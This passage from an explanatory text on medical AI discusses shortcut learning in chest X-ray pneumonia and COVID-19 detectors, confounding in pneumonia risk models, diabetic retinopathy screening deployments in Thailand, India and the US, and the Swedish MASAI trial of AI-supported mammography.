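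A pneumonia model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues split the pooled test images by hospital, the same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, both far below its score on the two combined. A model can do better on the combined set than on either part only if it ranks one hospital's patients above the other's. A rule that ignored the images and gave every patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

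The drop in Indiana is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the patients there were outpatients and only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled model also did better in Indiana than the models trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), though those differences may be due to chance. Pooling the data may well have improved the model, but it certainly inflated the score a developer would have reported.

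This matters when a hospital chooses a threshold. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each group of test images to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. Specificity was 71% on the pooled images, which might be acceptable for screening, but 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at both the NIH and Indiana. So in Indiana the model flagged 77% of the people without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the people it flagged had the disease.

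### A rule that reads only the hospital

For example, hospitals A and B might each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, with pneumonia in 30% of the images from A and 1% of those from B. A rule could then flag every image from A and none from B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy, flagged | 700 | 0 | 700 |
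| Healthy, unflagged | 0 | 990 | 990 |

On the pooled set, the sensitivity is 300/310, or 97%, and the specificity is 990/1,690, or 59%. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the rule scores the sick patient higher, with ties counted as half. There are 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 such pairs. In 297,000 of them, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and the rule ranks them correctly. In 7,000 the reverse holds, and the rule ranks them incorrectly. In the other 219,900, both patients come from the same hospital and get the same score. The AUROC is therefore (297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900, or about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

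A doctor at A would notice within a day that this rule flags everybody. A doctor at B would see no alerts, which is roughly what one expects where pneumonia is rare, even though the rule missed all ten cases. A real network's errors are harder to notice because it uses both the hospital and genuine signs in the lungs. It might raise the score of a borderline image at A and lower it at B, and each answer would look like a reasonable judgement about a difficult image.

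### Whether the model used the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from. It correctly recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could also identify the source from other parts of the image. In an average NIH image divided into a grid of 49 regions, about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

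This shows that the information was available, but a different network might not have used it. To find out, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of the pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on the pooled hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
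|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal disease rates, knowing the hospital didn't help predict disease, and the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. Only the fall is uncertain, because Indiana had just 39 cases. In the most extreme sets, a rule based only on the hospital would have scored about 0.76. This experiment is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital, because the researchers changed how useful that one cue was and the results changed with it.

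A model built within a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

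### COVID-19 detectors and the letter in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. COVID-19 images were scarce, so developers often took them from one collection and took images of healthy people or patients with other illnesses from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the disease almost perfectly. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated these detectors, calls this worst-case confounding in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School.

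DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to audit them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the next year. Their first dataset followed the usual method, combining 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19 and 408 images, most of them from COVID-19 patients, that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. Their second was meant to be cleaner, with images of patients with and without COVID-19 all coming from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

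In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report that the first detector's AUROC fell from 0.992 on new images from its own dataset to 0.76 on the Spanish images. The detector trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first detector's dataset. They describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance, which is correct if measured from 0.5, the score for guessing. The second drop surprised them more, because they had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts. But the Spanish images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while those with it came from several hospitals and a later period.

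The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop, and neither seems to account for most of it. The first was that the networks were too complex and had picked up accidental patterns that a simpler model would have missed. But two simpler models trained on the Spanish images both scored 0.92 on images from the same source and no more than 0.58 on outside images. The second was that the two datasets may have defined the disease differently, since images chosen for journals probably show clearer signs than images of everyone with a positive laboratory test. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19, the score on outside images rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

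To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the model's answer. Their method gradually blends a reference image into the X-ray and adds up each pixel's effect on the answer along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that journal authors had drawn, the edges of the picture, and the diaphragm. Critics had pointed out that saliency maps often fail to highlight the disease. The researchers suspected that the maps were accurate and that the models weren't relying on signs of the disease. In support of this, covering the pixels that the maps ranked highest in 100 images changed the models' answers more than covering random pixels did.

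Next they trained generative networks to make a COVID-19-negative X-ray look as if it came from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders. The detectors reliably classified the altered images as the opposite of the originals, so the alterations must have included most of what the detectors relied on.

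In the most direct test, the researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the side markers between one image with COVID-19 and one without. For the patient without COVID-19, the predicted log odds of the disease rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to about even. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect on that image. The marker swap had less practical effect on the COVID-19 patient's image, where the predicted probability fell from nearly 100% to about 99%. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the predicted probability from roughly 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These results come from single images, so the sizes of the effects may not be typical, but it is hard to imagine a medical reason for any of these changes.

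Even the 0.76 may overstate how well the first detector recognises COVID-19. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, just as well at a new hospital. If COVID-19 patients differ from other patients in these respects at both hospitals, a detector can use the difference at both and its score won't drop. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is an inference, because they didn't measure how much each shared cue contributed.

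These detectors probably harmed few patients, if any. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", mainly because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the published models reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. Had doctors relied on one, they would have received a probability with no mention of the marker behind it. (Later experiments tested whether doctors notice a wrong cue when the software shows it to them.)

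### Asthma as apparent protection

A pattern in the training data can also be real, hold at every hospital, and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

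Patients with asthma did die less often. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for someone with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The model therefore correctly estimated the risk of death under the care they had received, but the project needed the risk if they were sent home. Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma would die at home and 5% in intensive care. The records would show 5%, the model would rate them as low risk, and a hospital that followed the model would withhold the treatment that had kept the death rate low.

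The project team gave up the neural networks and used logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, but they had found it only because another method had printed it as a rule. They worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk.

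Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a model that adds up contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary hosted by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, mentions heart disease as well. Caruana's team believes that the 1990s network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

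Such a model needs repair before it can guide treatment, and an expert can do this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. It is hard to tell from the data how far to raise it, because few patients with asthma were treated as if they were low risk. The repair will also tend to make the model score worse on test data, where asthma is associated with survival. Caruana (2022) points out in later slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, presumably because they want to predict what will happen under ordinary care.

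A chest X-ray model can also learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a model may learn to detect tubes. It would then do well on test images from almost any hospital but might miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

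### Remedies and their limits

External validation catches cues that differ between hospitals, such as the side markers, but misses those the hospitals share, such as the chest tube, the asthma pattern and the patient's sex. It also needs enough sick patients, because with 39 cases, as in Indiana, a serious drop in performance could be mistaken for chance.

If every hospital in the training data has the same disease rate, recognising the hospital no longer helps a model predict the disease. In the five-set experiment, the gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana nearly disappeared when both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every institution in a study contribute patients both with and without the disease. However, balancing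 by discarding images can remove most of the positive cases. Matching Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate to the NIH's while keeping all its healthy patients would leave only about 340 of its 14,515 pneumonia images. Balancing also works only for the groups that are balanced, so equal rates at two hospitals do not remove the difference between the ward and the emergency department.

Some methods train a network to ignore where an image came from while still learning the disease. They help when source and disease are only weakly correlated. They fail when all the patients with the disease come from one source and all those without it come from another, as in the early COVID-19 data, because any feature that distinguishes the two groups also reveals the source, and the network is trained to ignore it.

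Developers can also remove the cues they know about, for example by cropping out markers or blanking everything except the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the images and still found signs of bias from the source databases. This fits the finding that most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the NIH as its source. A difference in contrast or compression affects the lungs as much as the corners. Audits with saliency maps and edited images can reveal more cues, but they require many images. Janizek warned in the Allen School article that a system may appear to behave well if one looks at only a few X-rays.

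Retraining a model on a hospital's own patients adapts it to the local machines and mix of disease. It also lets the model learn local shortcuts, and the model's accuracy may not last. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model trained at a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from the dataset used to build it, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021. The AUROC was 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, which overlapped with the first but continued until January 2022. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to retrain a model.

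Of these remedies, only monitoring after deployment can detect later changes, such as new scanners. Hospitals would need to break the results down by site, department and machine. In the two-hospital example, they would see an AUROC of 0.5 from the first month if they measured each hospital separately, instead of a respectable combined figure of 0.78. But this leaves few cases in each group. Where 1% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 images contain ten cases, and a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% means only two more missed patients. Someone also has to establish which patients were really ill, and, as with the sepsis labels, that judgement may come from clinicians who had seen the software's answer.

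### Whether larger models have outgrown shortcuts

Newer medical systems often start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. Vision-language models learn from images together with text, such as radiologists' reports. The networks in the experiments above were much smaller. The one Zech and colleagues used had just under seven million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The results therefore don't show whether scale has reduced the problem.

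Scaling up the data might help more than scaling up the network. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had little effect on the COVID-19 detectors, while changing the data or collecting better data had a large effect. Images from hundreds of hospitals would include many styles of side marker, and no single style would predict much. But disease rates would still differ between those hospitals. A larger network should be at least as good at recognising which hospital an image came from, and this would raise its pooled score, as in the 2018 study.

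More data of the same kind would not fix the asthma pattern. Ten times as many records from patients who received intensive care would give a more precise estimate of how rarely they die there, but no estimate of what would happen to them at home. Measuring the AUROC within each hospital as well as on the pooled images is an easy check for shortcuts based on the hospital, and it works for models of any size. A pooled score well above all the separate ones is a warning sign, as it was when the pooled score was 0.931 and the separate scores were 0.805 and 0.733.

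## Diabetic eye screening in Thailand with an accurate model in clinics it did not fit

Google's model for diabetic retinopathy was accurate on patients in Thailand but fitted badly into the clinics there. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, often without symptoms until the patient's sight is at risk. In the advanced stage, called proliferative, fragile new vessels grow. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that laser treatment and injections greatly reduce the risk. Health systems therefore try to regularly photograph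 the retinas of everyone with diabetes.

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* gives the actual figure as around 50%, citing a 2017 report.

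### What the model was meant to replace

Nurses in the Thai programme photograph the eye and look at the picture first. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that most of them felt they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one nurse said. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then waited another one to two weeks for answers. Some sent suspicious pictures by instant message and usually heard back within days. The whole process could take up to ten weeks.

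Google's software could in principle grade a photograph in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, found that on old photographs from the Thai programme, the software detected 97% of cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders.

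### Photographs the software refused to read

Emma Beede and her colleagues at Google visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the new system. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too unclear to grade. Some were blurred and others had dark areas. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the model had been trained on high-quality images. This difference in image quality was a form of dataset shift.

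Refusing unclear images is a sensible rule for a diagnostic model, since blur can hide the small bleeds that mark the disease. An unreadable photograph can also be a warning sign, because a cataract can blur the image. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, which is why screening programmes typically refer them for an examination. The rule causes no difficulty in a laboratory, where developers can exclude unreadable images and measure accuracy on the rest without leaving any patient waiting for a result.

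When the system rejected a picture, the nurse first tried retaking or editing it, which held up the queue. If that failed, the patient got no result, and the study's protocol automatically referred them to an eye specialist. That meant going to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The specialist may then have spent the appointment on someone with no eye problem, whose picture was rejected only because of the lighting in the room.

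Poor lighting also made a rejected photograph weaker evidence of disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have eyes that cannot be photographed clearly, and half of those 50 have eye disease. Referring all of them is clearly worthwhile. If bad lighting spoils the pictures of another 150 patients, of whom 10% have disease, the clinic refers 200 people, of whom 40 are sick. The positive predictive value of a rejected photograph drops from 50% to 20%. The software applies the same rule in both cases, but the clinic with bad lighting also refers 135 healthy people whom it could have cleared on the spot with better lighting.

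Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software ran on remote servers and clinics had to upload every image. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning, at a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some patients had to rebook.

The fieldwork did not measure whether anyone's sight suffered. The system also had advantages for nurses. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with it. Another said that doctors "don't believe us," and several nurses hoped the software's results would persuade doctors who dismissed their readings.

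### What a nurse could override

A nurse could take another photograph, but could not declare a rejected one normal. Automatic referral frustrated nurses who believed that the rejected image showed no disease. It is unclear how often they were right. They had practice in telling normal from abnormal, but unclear images are the most likely to mislead them too. Human readers also disagree about which images are usable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability* examined an urban American screening programme in which readers called anywhere from 3% to 27% of images ungradable.

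Nurses had one way around the rule, which was to discourage patients from joining the study. NZ Optics reports that some did this because an immediate referral might require too much time, money and travel. These nurses were overriding the software before it had produced any result, so a log of accepted and rejected advice would not have recorded their decisions. This may have spared some patients a pointless trip, but it also kept them from a test that was probably more sensitive than the usual one.

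In response, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This gave the override to people with the skill and authority to use it, but it also meant that these patients depended on a remote specialist, as they had before the software arrived. According to MIT Technology Review, the team was also considering training nurses to judge borderline cases themselves and adapting the model to handle imperfect images.

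### The prospective study and its over-readers

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software immediately gave a result and a referral recommendation, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety check. The study compared both the software and the regional specialists with a separate panel of retina specialists, whose readings were taken as correct. The accuracy figures are for disease that threatens sight.

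| | Software | Specialist over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The specialist's review, intended as a safety check, was less sensitive than the software, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The review could still help, depending on how the clinic combines the two readings. If the specialist's reading always replaces the software's, sensitivity falls to the specialist's 84.8%. If the clinic refers everyone whom either of them flags, sensitivity is at least 91.4%, and higher if they miss different patients, but there are more false alarms. In the worst case, where the two never wrongly flag the same healthy person, specificity would drop to about 91%.

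The study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of diabetic disease. The 95% specificity for retinopathy is therefore a poor guide to how many people had to travel.

Yuan and Lee (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published alongside the study, that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a routine service that used them as second readers might do worse. They describe other advantages, such as patients being more likely to attend a referral they receive on the spot, as "implied but unproven". They also doubt that more screening will help where the health system has no capacity to treat the people screening finds. That objection seems right for a country with 200 retinal specialists, and it also applies to referrals for unreadable photographs.

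### After 600,000 screenings

In *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, Google later announced that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand. The partners aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, including one million by the Thai partner, Perceptra (Google, 2025). They still needed local regulatory approval at the time of the announcement.

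The best evidence on routine use comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where the software had screened more than 600,000 patients by 2025. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, drew random samples about once a quarter and had three American ophthalmologists grade each image. Among the 4,537 patients in the final sample, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so all the severe cases were still referred.

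The researchers call this a miss rate of 0% and estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease. But only 146 people in the sample had severe disease, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, as many as 450 people could have gone home without a referral. The study also kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. When the researchers included macular oedema, the share of patients who should have had a referral and did not get one was 3.7%.

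Ungradable images were as common as in Thailand. The software rejected 20.9% of the sample, while the ophthalmologists found 13.1% unreadable. It therefore rejected at least 351 images that the ophthalmologists could read, about one patient in 13. The clinics' procedure allowed up to three photographs of each eye, then drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed. Age made the most difference. The software rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. Brant and colleagues say that Google set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis on the images that pass, and that each institution could in principle choose another. A looser threshold would mean fewer journeys for older patients but more diagnoses from images of doubtful quality.

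The type of clinic determined whether a person could correct the software. In large hospitals, an ophthalmologist examined every patient in full. In the smaller vision centres, technicians examined patients and an ophthalmologist reviewed each case by video or another remote link. In the diabetes clinics, patients had a photograph and the software's grade, but no full eye examination. The study reports one set of accuracy figures for all these sites, so it does not show whether the software was equally reliable in the diabetes clinics, where nobody checked its grades.

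Other models have done less well when moved into ordinary clinics. Mona Duggal and colleagues (2025) tested three algorithms that had already been validated elsewhere before installing one in public outpatient clinics in India. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. The team chose an algorithm with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. A hospital that relied on the published validations might have picked a worse one.

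The connection problem looks easier to solve. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* describes a system, tested in Pune, that runs entirely on a handheld camera built around a smartphone. Photographs don't need to be uploaded, but working offline does not fix blurred ones.

### A result without a specialist's reading

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first medical AI to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. (Other companies have since obtained clearance for similar retinal systems.) The decision was based on the 900-participant trial that Sánchez describes, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. It ran at ten American primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after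 four hours of training. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the trial's targets were fixed in advance and an outside reading centre in Wisconsin determined which participants had diabetic eye disease.

That centre's photographs, taken by certified photographers, were three-dimensional and covered more than twice as much of the retina as those given to the software. The centre also had scans that measure retinal thickness. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%, and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 others. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

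The stricter reference also matters for the Indian results. In the American trial, scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the reading centre's experts could see it in photographs of only six of them. A study that takes its correct answers from photographs alone, as the Indian one did, will count most such patients as healthy. IDx-DR's 87% therefore can't be fairly compared with the Indian 97%, which also refers to a different degree of disease.

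IDx-DR also has an image-quality rule, but far fewer patients ended up without a result. Within seconds of a photograph, the software showed the operator whether the picture was good enough and, if not, whether the problem was the quality or the part of the eye in view. After repeated failures it recommended drops to widen the pupil, which 24% of participants needed. Overall, 96% of participants got a result. Of the 33 who did not, ten had more than mild disease, so referring them was worthwhile. The clinics had time for repeat photographs and drops because they were not photographing dozens of patients an hour.

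When no specialist can overrule the software, other safeguards have to limit the harm from its mistakes. One is to restrict which patients it can be used for. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults of 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, which excludes people already known to be at high risk. Another is that an eye-care provider examines everyone the software flags, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit but should not lead to unnecessary treatment. Clinicians can therefore override only positive results, as when nurses check a sepsis alert.

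Nobody reviews the people the software clears. Most of those it missed in the trial had milder disease. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy and 47 of the 51 whose disease threatened their sight. American guidelines recommend yearly checks for people with no or mild retinopathy, so a missed patient should get another chance. The next check is less likely to find the disease if the software missed it for a lasting reason, such as damage outside the area the camera covers. A negative result also does not rule out other eye diseases. The software did not flag six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

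Results elsewhere have varied with the definition of disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study of IDx-DR in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard.

The strongest argument for accepting such misses is that many patients would otherwise not be examined at all. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye checks, and a test at the family doctor's office saves them an appointment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye check to 100%. Few patients seem to have had access to such screening so far. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients that contained only 3,440 billing records for AI eye screening from 2019 to 2023.

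## Breast screening with AI in a large trial and in experiments with wrong advice

The eye clinics in Thailand and India turned to software because they had too few specialists. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The programmes want to know whether software can safely take over part of this double reading. Two radiologists decide difficult cases together in a consensus meeting. In Norway the two readers work independently, while in Skåne, the region of southern Sweden around Malmö, the second reader sees the first one's assessment.

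The second reader finds cancers that the first missed. In a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers and double reading detected 73.9%. But screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so nearly all second readings are of healthy women. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

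### An earlier generation of software

Breast clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, introduced in the early 2000s, before large studies had tested it in ordinary use. This older software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram using features that engineers had specified by hand. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that it produced many false marks. A large study of community practices found that it did not improve the accuracy of screening and made it worse by some measures.

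*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites one such study, by Fenton and colleagues. After clinics introduced the software, detection of in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, an increase that could be due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false positives and higher costs. Radiologists could ignore any mark they thought was wrong, but this did not prevent the extra false positives.

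### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The newer software, which uses neural networks, was better tested in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southern Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Another 172 women declined to take part. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did.

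The software, Transpara 1.7, scores each examination from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots and scored each one. Lång and colleagues report how this worked for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

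| Score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software failed to score another 306 women, who had standard double reading. About 85% of the cancers were among the 7% of women whose images two radiologists read. Having a second radiologist read the images of everyone with a score of 1 to 7 would have added more than 30,000 readings in a group where the first reader found six cancers.

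Radiologists had instructions to read the whole examination before switching on the software's marks, so they formed their own view before seeing where the software had found something. However, they could see the software's score in their worklist from the start, and a score below 10 meant that no second radiologist would routinely look. Every woman still had at least one radiologist read her images, whereas a septic patient with a low score triggers no alert.

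Lång and colleagues showed the score early because they wanted to make use of automation bias, which is usually considered a danger. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was rare among women with that score, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common.

### Results in three stages

The first report was a safety check on 80,033 women. The researchers feared that single reading would miss cancers, and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported the cancers found in the full trial, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the last stage, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and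 specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
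| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection rose by 29% and the number of readings fell by 44%, or 48,444, with almost no change in false positives. The trial did not measure reading time, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction would save nearly 1,000 hours.

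The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI, and it narrowly did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which overstates the evidence. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

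The higher sensitivity with AI is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of screen-detected and interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, so the totals are 420 and 355 cancers. Randomisation should have produced groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these were probably slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at the next round. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. Cancers of either kind in the double-reading group don't count as missed, because they did not surface within the follow-up period. Without the 65 extra cancers, sensitivity with AI would be 273/355, or 77%.

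The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on whether the extra detection helps patients. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection should help most with such cancers. Low-grade in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

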